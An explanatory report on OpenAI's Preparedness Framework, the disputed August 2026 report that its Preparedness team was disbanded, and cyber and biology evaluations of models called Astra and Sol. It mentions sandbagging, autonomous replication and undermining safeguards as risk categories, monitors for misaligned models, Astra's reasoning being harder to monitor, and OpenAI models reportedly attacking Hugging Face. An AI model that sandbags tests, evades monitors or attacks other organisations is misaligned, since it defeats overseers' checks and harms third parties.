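# How OpenAI redistributed its preparedness work after the reported end of its Preparedness team in 2026

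## What preparedness work is and who ran it until July 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and passed the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team in a statement that now appears at the top of TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). But the company confirmed that research leaders for separate risk areas now report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

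OpenAI uses "preparedness" to mean the safety work of finding out whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe, or help someone else cause one, and designing measures to prevent that. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a published policy, sets danger levels for models and what the company must do at each. It covers only "severe harm", by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles other safety problems, such as fraud, abusive content and a chatbot's responses to a distressed teenager, under other policies.

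OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework for itself and can change it. Laws in California and the European Union now require large AI developers to document how they handle the most serious risks. To comply with these laws, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires.

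### The version in force

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework, a beta, on 18 December 2023. The second is dated 15 April 2025. A third was being prepared when the dispute over the team began. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewriting had begun, now that models were approaching or reaching danger levels that were only hypothetical when the framework was written.

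Version 2 still applied two weeks later. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI declared a new model, Astra, to be its first at Critical, the higher of the framework's two danger levels. The two conditions it applied were those of version 2, almost word for word. The July change in the team therefore took place under version 2, and that is the text to measure it against. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had made the promised update.

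### From threat model to recommendation

Before any testing, OpenAI decides which capabilities to watch. A capability becomes a *tracked category*, which OpenAI measures at every release the framework covers, if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must reach the severity described above. It must be "net new", meaning that it could not have been caused at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker with the tools of about 2021. And the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

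The list has three capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. The 2023 version also included persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in 2025, saying the risk did not fit the definition of severe harm.

Five further capabilities are *research categories*. OpenAI either cannot yet measure them rigorously or sees them as dangerous mainly because they could undermine its other defences. They are:

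- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long harmful operation without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly in a test
- autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself and gathers resources
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

Sandbagging illustrates why OpenAI keeps this second list. If a model hides its abilities in a safety test, the result is worthless, so the framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes the behaviour or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can really do.

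For each tracked category, staff then write a threat model that describes who might cause the harm, how they might do it, and what the AI would have to contribute. In biology, for example, a novice with basic technical training might try to make a known biological weapon. Each threat model leads to a *threshold*, a description of the AI ability that would make the danger meaningfully greater. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves the threat models.

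The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do the dangerous thing. OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so testers use a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. Even then, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

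Most of these tests are automated, and OpenAI calls them scalable evaluations. For each one, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score above which the model may have reached the danger level. For biological weapons, domain experts wrote questions on five stages of making one: the first idea, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some questions cover how to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Other tests check whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order precursor materials over the internet. These tests are only proxies for the ability to make a weapon, so OpenAI can also run slower "deep dives" to check the automated results. These may involve specialists who try to misuse the model, independent assessors, or experiments in a wet laboratory.

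OpenAI explained in version 2 that it could now improve models more often, and with less new training, so it needed automated testing to keep up. Critics saw a risk in this pace. In April 2025, Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter on AI and capitalism, pointed out that the Financial Times had just reported a cut in OpenAI's safety testing time from months to days. A company spokesperson responded that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous".

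The framework covers only some releases. These are new frontier models, meaning those at the leading edge of capability; agents that substantially advance capability, even if only OpenAI's own staff use them; major changes in how the company offers an existing model; and small updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. The SAG decides unclear cases. In the same week that it published version 2 of the framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

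Staff gather the test results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG, which compares the results with the threshold. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not decide the outcome. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs a deep dive.

If the model has crossed, it needs safeguards, and OpenAI undertakes to start building them as soon as a crossing looks likely. The framework separates harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions without anyone telling it to. Against malicious users, OpenAI can train the model to refuse, monitor for people who get past the refusals, and restrict access to those it trusts. For a misaligned model it has to argue something different:

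- that the model lacks the ability to act alone
- that it reliably follows human values or instructions
- that people and other AI systems are watching it closely enough to intervene
- that it has no channel through which to do damage

Security controls, which have threat models of their own, come on top.

A second document, the Safeguards Report, matches each route to harm with the measures that should block it. It also covers how well those measures work, how much risk remains, and the gaps in the evidence. After reading both reports, the SAG can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees that decision.

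OpenAI summarizes this work for the public in a system card, the safety report it publishes with a major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens by reporting that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity and describes the protections OpenAI added in response. It also includes less flattering results, including that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Nearly every step requires judgement. Someone has to pick the indicative score, decide how hard to push the model in testing, and decide when the remaining risk is small enough. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no general figure. So it matters a good deal who does the work and how much standing they have. Yet the body of the framework does not assign any of the technical steps to the Preparedness team by name. It assigns evaluations to "our team", reviews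 to the SAG and decisions to the leadership. Those provisions would not have stopped OpenAI from moving the technical steps to other staff.

### High and Critical

The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's short summary of version 2, a model with High capability could widen an existing pathway to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open a pathway that has never existed.

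| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | Creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, with no ready precedent |
| During development | Appropriate security controls | Safeguards and security controls that sufficiently minimise the risk, whether or not OpenAI plans a release; until it has specified what would meet this standard, it must halt further development |
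| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

At the High level, most of the obligations concern letting other people use the model. At the Critical level, they also cover work inside OpenAI, because the company considers such a model dangerous even when only its own staff and computers have contact with it. The Astra system card accordingly describes safeguards for internal use as required by the framework. The abilities that count as High or Critical differ between tracked categories, as do some of the required protections.

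The framework's Critical rules were theoretical until Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical in any category. OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity only in February 2026. The Preparedness team spent its first two and a half years preparing for the Critical level, which OpenAI judged its models to have reached about a month after the July change.

The two-level scheme dates from April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the earlier policy, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Version 2 removed the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in how it carried out the work. It allows OpenAI to release a model with High capability once the safeguards are good enough. Experts were split on the new version. Some praised its clearer categories and its new attention to models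 that replicate themselves or evade safeguards.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was objecting to a change in how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI had earlier promised to test versions with extra training in dangerous fields such as bioengineering, which gives an idea of what a well-equipped attacker might achieve. Version 2 mentions such training only as an example of what testers should do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the files that would let anyone run and modify it. OpenAI mostly keeps its weights private, so the new commitment is much narrower.

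Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

### The team from 2023 to the spring of 2025

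OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023, in a post titled *Frontier risk and preparedness*, and put Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge. Some accounts, including Obsolete's, wrongly date the team from 18 December 2023, when OpenAI released its first preparedness framework.

Mądry led the team for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. Days later, a group of US senators wrote to the chief executive, Sam Altman, about safety at the company. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over as head, and Tejal Patwardhan began managing the team's daily operations.

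In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than humans. In October it broke up the group that advised on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and moved its members to other departments. The Preparedness team remained, but its second head, Candela, did not stay long. OpenAI had again made no announcement when he wrote on LinkedIn in mid-April 2025 that he had left the role three weeks earlier to become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare applications.

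When Obsolete asked about the departure, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had recently restructured its safety organisation and brought "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months. The spokesperson said she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. The journalist paraphrased the spokesperson as saying that the preparedness work itself was now "distributed across multiple teams", which dealt with things like capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations.

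According to OpenAI, preparedness work had spread beyond the Preparedness team more than a year before the July change. This makes it less likely that OpenAI broke up a single, self-contained unit all at once in 2026. The extent of the earlier distribution is less clear, because OpenAI did not list the teams, and the new framework, which it published the same day, shortly after Obsolete had contacted it, did not name the members of the SAG. The division of labour seems to have been unclear even to people inside OpenAI. "I could never really tell what we had promised", a former employee wrote to Obsolete, adding that it was equally unclear whether OpenAI had kept the promises or who was working on them.

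In 2025, according to the spokesperson, OpenAI divided the work by type of task, with some people measuring what models could do and others building the defences. The division of July 2026 is by subject, with separate owners for biological risk and for cyber, as TNW reported. Under a division by task, somebody has to pass findings about biological weapons from the testers to the people who build the safeguards. Under a division by subject, one leader can handle a biological risk from testing through to safeguards, but somebody else has to compare it with the risks in cybersecurity and self-improvement. A head of preparedness could do either job, and OpenAI was looking for one at the end of 2025.

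### A new head of preparedness

OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025, about nine months after Candela had left it. The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity and was in Safety Systems, the OpenAI organisation responsible for safeguards and evaluations. The new head would lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, and would build and coordinate threat models, capability evaluations and mitigations as a single process. Given the April 2025 statement, this looks like an attempt to put one person in charge of work that had spread across several teams.

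The pay attracted a lot of attention, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* noted. The job went to Dylan Scandinaro, who joined in February 2026 from Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI employees. He was the third person to hold the title of head of preparedness in less than two and a half years.

Court testimony gives some idea of the size of the organisation around the new head. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who sits on OpenAI's board and chairs the SSC, listed the company's safety groups and said that it had about 200 safety staff. That figure covers far more than preparedness work, so the Preparedness team can have been only part of it, and even closing the team completely would have left most of the safety staff in place. Headcount is a poor guide to influence,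 however, and the former employee's remark about Mądry concerned how much authority one person in a safety role had.

Scandinaro had been in the job for about five months when the July change came. The management above Scandinaro had also just changed. Wired reported, in a story summarised by Gizmodo, that Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety teams, left in July and that Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under Mia Glaese, a vice-president.

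## What was reported in August 2026 and how OpenAI answered

The Financial Times published its report on the Preparedness team no later than Sunday 16 August 2026. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is dated that day. IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a short item on a Chinese technology site, appeared at 07:03 Beijing time on 17 August, which was still Sunday evening in New York. The report may be a day or two older, but Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, from Friday 14 August, covered the recent departures from OpenAI's management and cited a different Financial Times story from the same week without mentioning the Preparedness team.

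Other outlets repeated the report on Monday 17 August, and some added claims of their own. OpenAI answered on Tuesday 18 August.

### What the Financial Times reported

O'Brien, in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, summarised the report for the technology site The Verge. According to this summary, OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its responsibilities among existing teams by area, such as biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, the team's head, would now focus on the implications of "recursive self-improving" AI. The news site TNW (The Next Web) added that, also according to the report, senior staff in those teams had received the work.

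Even in the Financial Times' account, OpenAI continued its preparedness work. *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, an article on the Israeli business news site CTech, says so explicitly. The Financial Times' claim was about who did the work and whether a separate team still existed to do it.

The Financial Times also described staff who were frustrated and burnt out after repeated reorganisations. One source told the newspaper of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". CTech quoted the remark after a long list of executive departures, as a comment on morale across the company, and it is not evidence that OpenAI had started testing its models less carefully.

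Jan Leike, who ran the Superalignment team until he resigned in 2024, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products", according to O'Brien. Leike had used the same phrase publicly when he resigned, two years before the July change, so the comment is better read as a long-held view of the company than as information about the Preparedness team.

None of the outlets that repeated the story explained the Financial Times's basis for reporting that OpenAI had disbanded the team. An internal announcement would be strong evidence, but one unhappy employee's account would be weaker, particularly since people inside a company can disagree about whether a team that has lost its leader and much of its work still exists.

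### How the story changed in the retelling

Within days, six outlets ran the story in English, Spanish and Chinese. All six were relaying the Financial Times, and some also drew on each other, so their coverage does not independently confirm the story.

The Chinese item from IT之家, for example, follows O'Brien's text almost point by point. O'Brien had joked in an aside that a serious risk might be a model that went rogue and hacked another company, alluding to the recent attack by OpenAI's own models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT之家 presented the joke as a real example of the extreme scenarios the team worked on. It also changed the "existing teams" that received the work to existing "business teams".

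TNW made a similar unsupported inference in its original article of 17 August, which placed the decisions with senior people "inside the teams shipping the product". According to O'Brien and CTech, the Financial Times had mentioned only existing teams, which could include safety teams. The difference matters because staff who judge whether a model is dangerous would have a serious conflict of interest if they worked for the managers trying to release it.

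The headline of Miranda's (2026) article for the Spanish-language site Hipertextual, *OpenAI disuelve al equipo que evaluaba los riesgos catastróficos de su IA*, presents the team's dissolution as fact, but the opening sentence uses "habría disuelto", a form that Spanish journalists use for reports they have not confirmed. Miranda concluded that the reorganisation would leave OpenAI without any group devoted solely to anticipating catastrophic scenarios. That conclusion follows only if OpenAI closed the team and put nothing similar in its place.

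An AI system wrote the text of the OECD entry, which presents the dissolution as fact and omits OpenAI's denial. The entry classifies the event as an "AI Hazard", meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The stated reason is that OpenAI had removed dedicated oversight of catastrophic risks. The OECD warns readers not to report the database's contents as the OECD's official view. The entry helps date the story but is not evidence that the story is true.

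### OpenAI's statement and the two corrections

The technology site Engadget published Dent (2026), *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, at 08:45 UTC on 17 August. Engadget added a statement from OpenAI to the article at 08:21 UTC the next day, and TNW did the same with its own article about six hours later.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW. The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders across cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement capabilities", all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Those areas are the framework's three tracked categories. The spokesperson did not name the leaders, say when they had started in their roles, or say who, if anyone, now headed the Preparedness team.

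The two outlets handled the denial differently. Engadget replaced its headline and apologised. It also added that it "understands" that the exit of the team's head is the only change. Journalists tend to use that verb for information from a source they will not name. The source may well have been OpenAI, but Engadget did not attribute the claim to the company, and the claim is not in the spokesperson's quoted words. Engadget also left the body of the article largely as it was, so the corrected version still refers to "staff cuts" and a "streamlining process", which are hard to reconcile with a note that only one thing has changed.

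TNW left its article unchanged and added an update above it. In the update, TNW reported that OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report and admitted, "We did not seek comment before publication, and should have done." TNW did not concede that the report was wrong. It argued that the Financial Times had described senior staff in existing teams taking responsibility for areas such as biology and cyber, and that this arrangement "is not in dispute".

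Engadget's apology does not prove that the original story was false. Engadget had relayed the Financial Times's reporting, and on 18 August it received a denial from OpenAI. Apart from the unattributed line about the head, neither outlet published new evidence about the team. TNW wrote that afternoon that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and no later withdrawal or amendment has come to light.

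### Which claims OpenAI answered

The same headline covered several claims, and OpenAI's two-sentence statement addressed only some of them. The table below marks a claim as "confirmed" if OpenAI said the same thing on the record, "clarified" if it gave its own version, "disputed" if it denied the claim, and "unanswered" if its statement did not address it.

| Claim | Who made it | What OpenAI said on the record | Status |
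|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July | The Financial Times; other outlets repeated it | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" | Disputed |
| Senior staff in existing teams took over biology and cyber | The Financial Times; TNW judged it "not in dispute" | It has research leaders for these areas and for AI self-improvement; nothing on a transfer of work | Clarified |
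| The leaders for the separate risk areas report to Saachi Jain | OpenAI, in its statement | The same | Confirmed |
| Scandinaro ceased to be head of the team | The Financial Times; Engadget "understands" that the head's exit is the only change | Nothing | Unanswered |
| Scandinaro moved to work on AI self-improvement | The Financial Times | It has a research leader for that area, whom it did not name | Unanswered |
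| The change was "streamlining" before a stock market listing | Dent; TNW, citing Engadget; Miranda in similar terms | Nothing | Unanswered |
| OpenAI cut jobs | Dent wrote of "staff cuts"; TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job | Nothing | Unanswered |

TNW's phrase "not in dispute" is somewhat stronger than OpenAI's statement supports. OpenAI said that it had leaders for each area, but not that they had taken over work from the Preparedness team, that they belonged to other teams, or that any of this had happened in July. The spokesperson could have meant that the leaders were part of the Preparedness team. But TNW is right that OpenAI had a chance to deny splitting the work by subject and instead described a set of leaders consistent with such a split.

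No account contradicts the claim about Scandinaro. TNW described the new brief as narrower than the old one and, "on most accounts", harder. But the Financial Times, as O'Brien summarised it, reported only that Scandinaro would focus on the implications of self-improving AI, which could involve studying them without being in charge of testing for self-improvement. Scandinaro may be the leader for AI self-improvement whom the spokesperson did not name, but the August coverage does not establish this.

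The claim about streamlining has the weakest support. The word appears in quotation marks in Engadget's original headline, which suggests someone had used it, but it is missing from O'Brien's and CTech's summaries. TNW then wrote that "the company calls it a streamlining process, as Engadget noted", so its claim depends on Engadget's. Miranda wrote of an optimisation process ahead of the listing, again in the conditional. None of them quoted a named person at OpenAI using the word about the Preparedness team.

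TNW and Miranda both reported that Sam Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, and both connected this with the closure of Sora, OpenAI's video generation app. OpenAI could drop Sora, a consumer product, at will, but it has promised preparedness work in a published policy, so the comparison needs evidence that Altman's instruction extended to that work. TNW acknowledged that the restructuring answered only "by implication, rather than in words" whether safety was a side quest.

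The listing helps explain why so many reporters read the July change as a business decision. Axios found that a wave of top executives had left in the month before the report as OpenAI rearranged its leadership for the stock market. One of its sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders, but that source was talking about executives, and the article does not connect the listing to the Preparedness team.

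Those departures may also lie behind Dent's "staff cuts". Axios listed several people with safety roles among those who had left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had earlier led AI safety teams. A writer could easily confuse these exits with a reorganisation of the Preparedness team. Neither O'Brien nor CTech mentioned redundancies in the team, and TNW, which had not yet spoken to the company, wrote only that nobody "appears" to have lost a job. On balance, the evidence points away from job cuts but does not rule them out.

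### What Greg Brockman's remark referred to

Before OpenAI's denial became widely known, one remark by Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, seemed to confirm the story. Brockman had said that OpenAI's technological advances required "more robust" safeguards, and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". CTech presented the remark as the company's explanation for the change.

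CTech gave no date or occasion for Brockman's remark. The quoted words do not mention the Preparedness team, and "the restructuring" is CTech's phrase, not part of the quotation. If Brockman was talking about the team, then OpenAI's president had acknowledged and defended its restructuring, and the denial of 18 August would look like a dispute over wording.

They better fit OpenAI's merger of its safety organisation into its research organisation in July. The Next Web reported at the time, in an article on Heidecke's departure, that Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, wanted safety staff involved in decisions about a model from the start, not only in a final check before launch. Brockman's list of research, safety, security and model development reads like a description of that merger. Dividing preparedness work between biology and cybersecurity is a smaller change that could be made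 with or without bringing research and safety closer together.

CTech's article also contains mistakes that make it unwise to rely on where it places a quotation. It calls Denise Dresser the chief financial officer, but Axios and TNW both call her the chief revenue officer. It also lists the mission alignment team among the Preparedness team's predecessors, but OpenAI set up mission alignment in 2024, a year after the Preparedness team.

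The most likely explanation is that Brockman was defending the wider July reorganisation, and that CTech applied his remark to the part of it that was in the news. The two events were close in time and involved similar people, so OpenAI may have regarded the July change as part of the merger. Even then, Brockman would have been explaining why OpenAI moved safety work closer to research, and he does not concede in the quoted words that the Preparedness team had ceased to exist. The Brockman comments that Axios quoted do not clarify this either, because some come from a blog post about Dresser handing over the revenue organisation to a successor, and the others from a July roundtable with reporters, where he talked about computing power and the economy it would support.

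### Whether "disbanded" is the right word

A team in a company normally has members, a head, and a mandate, meaning a job that only that team is responsible for. A team that loses all three has plainly been disbanded, but if it loses only one or two, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to call it disbanded.

The Preparedness team clearly had all three when it began. *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a recruitment notice posted on the Effective Altruism Forum when OpenAI announced the team in 2023, names Aleksander Mądry as its leader and mentions two early members. It also describes the team's mandate, which was to be the main team evaluating, forecasting and assessing catastrophic risk. The team would also coordinate preparations for artificial general intelligence, including working out which protective measures OpenAI needed, and would write and maintain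 the company's policy on developing risky models, the forerunner of the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's mission alignment team is a useful comparison because its end was much less ambiguous. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported early in 2026 that OpenAI had moved all seven of the team's employees to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". OpenAI later confirmed to TechCrunch that the members now had other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

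The August denial carries some weight because OpenAI does not automatically deny such reports. It had confirmed the substance of a very similar one six months earlier. In that case, Platformer reported how many people were on the mission alignment team and what had happened to them. Coverage of the Preparedness team describes only where its responsibilities and its head moved, and nobody has published a number for the rest of the team.

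The next table compares what each account implies about the three parts of a team after July.

| Account | Own members | Own head | Own mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Financial Times, as O’Brien and CTech relayed it | Implies that the group no longer exists; does not say where its members went | Asserts that Scandinaro moved to other work, according to O'Brien; CTech does not mention it | Asserts that OpenAI divided it among existing teams |
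| OpenAI's statement | Denies that the team is gone; does not say who is in it | Leaves open | Leaves open; names the three areas but not the team's part in them |
| Engadget, in its correction | Implies no change, though the article still mentions staff cuts | Asserts that the head left the role | Implies no change |
| TNW | Asserts in its article that the team shut down, adds OpenAI's denial above it | Asserts that Scandinaro moved | Asserts that OpenAI split it and that no single team "holds the whole picture" |
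| Miranda | Asserts that no dedicated group remains | Asserts that Scandinaro moved | Asserts that OpenAI divided it by area |

The accounts agree most closely about the head. O'Brien, Engadget, TNW and Miranda all reported that the head had left the role, and OpenAI did not contradict them or announce a successor. CTech did not mention the head, but it said the area leaders all report to Jain. If the team had a head, one would expect them to report to that person. But the lack of a head is a weak reason to call a team disbanded. The post had already been empty for most of 2025, and Obsolete covered the previous head's departure as a change of leadership, not as the end of the team.

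What happened to the Preparedness team's mandate is harder to judge. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split it, which is consistent with OpenAI having separate leaders for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. But OpenAI says several teams already shared the work in April 2025, so the July change may have taken less away from the Preparedness team than the headlines implied.

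Some of the team's original mandate does not divide neatly by subject. Somebody has to maintain the framework and decide whether a High rating in biology means a level of danger comparable to a High rating in cybersecurity. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so that work had not stopped. OpenAI still had people to do one of the jobs it gave the team in 2023, but they may not have been the Preparedness team. Neither the spokesperson's statement nor the coverage of it identified who was responsible for the framework as a whole.

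The evidence is thinnest on what happened to the team's members, which would settle whether the team was disbanded. OpenAI's denial could be true in at least two ways. A group of people may still work together under the name Preparedness, without a separate head and reporting to Jain. In that case, the Financial Times was wrong to call the team disbanded, and Engadget's understanding that only the head had changed is close to the truth. Or OpenAI may use "the Preparedness team" to mean everyone who does preparedness work, wherever they sit in the company. In that case, the Financial Times could be right that the separate unit was gone, and OpenAI's denial would still be true by its own definition.

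The second possibility is plausible, given how OpenAI had described the work in 2025. In its statement, OpenAI went straight from the denial to a list of research leaders, as if having leaders in each area proved that the team still existed. It could more simply have said how many people were on the team or who was running it. A company may have ordinary reasons for not discussing its staff with reporters, so the omission is only mild evidence for the newspaper's version.

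The best-supported account is that the Preparedness team lost its head at the end of July and that OpenAI now has separate leaders for the three risk areas, all reporting to its head of safety. The public evidence suggests that more changed than the head's departure, but it does not show that the team was disbanded. Whether a distinct Preparedness team still exists under the three leaders depends on who belongs to it, which OpenAI did not say.

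## How the work is divided by risk area

The three areas in OpenAI's August statement are the framework's three tracked categories. OpenAI still used these categories after the July change to assess its newest models in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November.

The match suggests that OpenAI divided the work by the framework's existing categories. Each category has its own threat model, thresholds and required safeguards, and OpenAI reports test results for each one separately, so a leader can take over a category without any change to the policy. But the framework also covers work outside the three categories, and OpenAI did not say in its statement who does that work. The spokesperson may also have simply recited the framework's list, which would make the match weaker evidence of how OpenAI is organised. According to TNW and O'Brien, the Financial Times had named only biology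 and cyber.

OpenAI's models are much closer to the next threshold in some areas than in others. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before GPT-6.2 Astra, at High in two areas. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) summarised the November ratings, which are higher in two areas and unchanged in biology.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
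|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Critical | High | High |

### Cybersecurity

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by running complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations.

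A model counts as Critical if it can do either of two things. One is to build working "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker, for many well-defended critical systems without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's most direct test of the zero-day condition used real software. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI's security experts gave the model source code, debugging tools and a goal, and could supervise but not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the released version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and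 took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

OpenAI learned less from the automated tests, partly because some had become too easy for Astra. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest effort setting. Some of that score came from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different flaw from 2024 that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

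An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Test conditions may explain some of the difference from the OpenAI experts' results, since Irregular tested without internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed web access and up to 64 subagents working in parallel. Because both Critical conditions depend on the target being "hardened", whoever leads this area has to judge how well defended a target must be before a successful attack counts.

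OpenAI's first defence against malicious users is for the model to refuse their requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other software monitors the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer and can pause the output while a second check determines whether to block it.

The company also reserves the most sensitive abilities for vetted defenders, through a programme called Daybreak. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% with Daybreak's "Blue" access.

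To guard against unauthorised actions by the model itself, OpenAI relies first on training and then on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop the work. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

OpenAI has not named the leader for cybersecurity, and none of the press coverage does.

### Biology and chemistry

A model is High in this area if it gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could have done using the tools of 2021. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US health authorities' most serious class. It would also be Critical if, connected to the right equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a regulated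 or new biological threat without human intervention.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against the High and Critical levels with different sets of questions. The High questions cover laboratory troubleshooting, on the theory that a lack of practical know-how is a novice's main obstacle. For the Critical questions, the model has to predict the results of unpublished or specialised experiments, which OpenAI uses as a proxy for the ability to design something new.

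| Level | Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 63.1% |
| High | Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 45.4% |
| High | Know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | 90.0% |
| High | Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| Critical | Whether altered virus shells assemble properly | 0.60 | 0.53 |
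| Critical | How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | How a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer in the percentages for the High tests, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. The adjustment matters most for the test of unwritten know-how, where Astra's raw score of 63.3% was well under the threshold.

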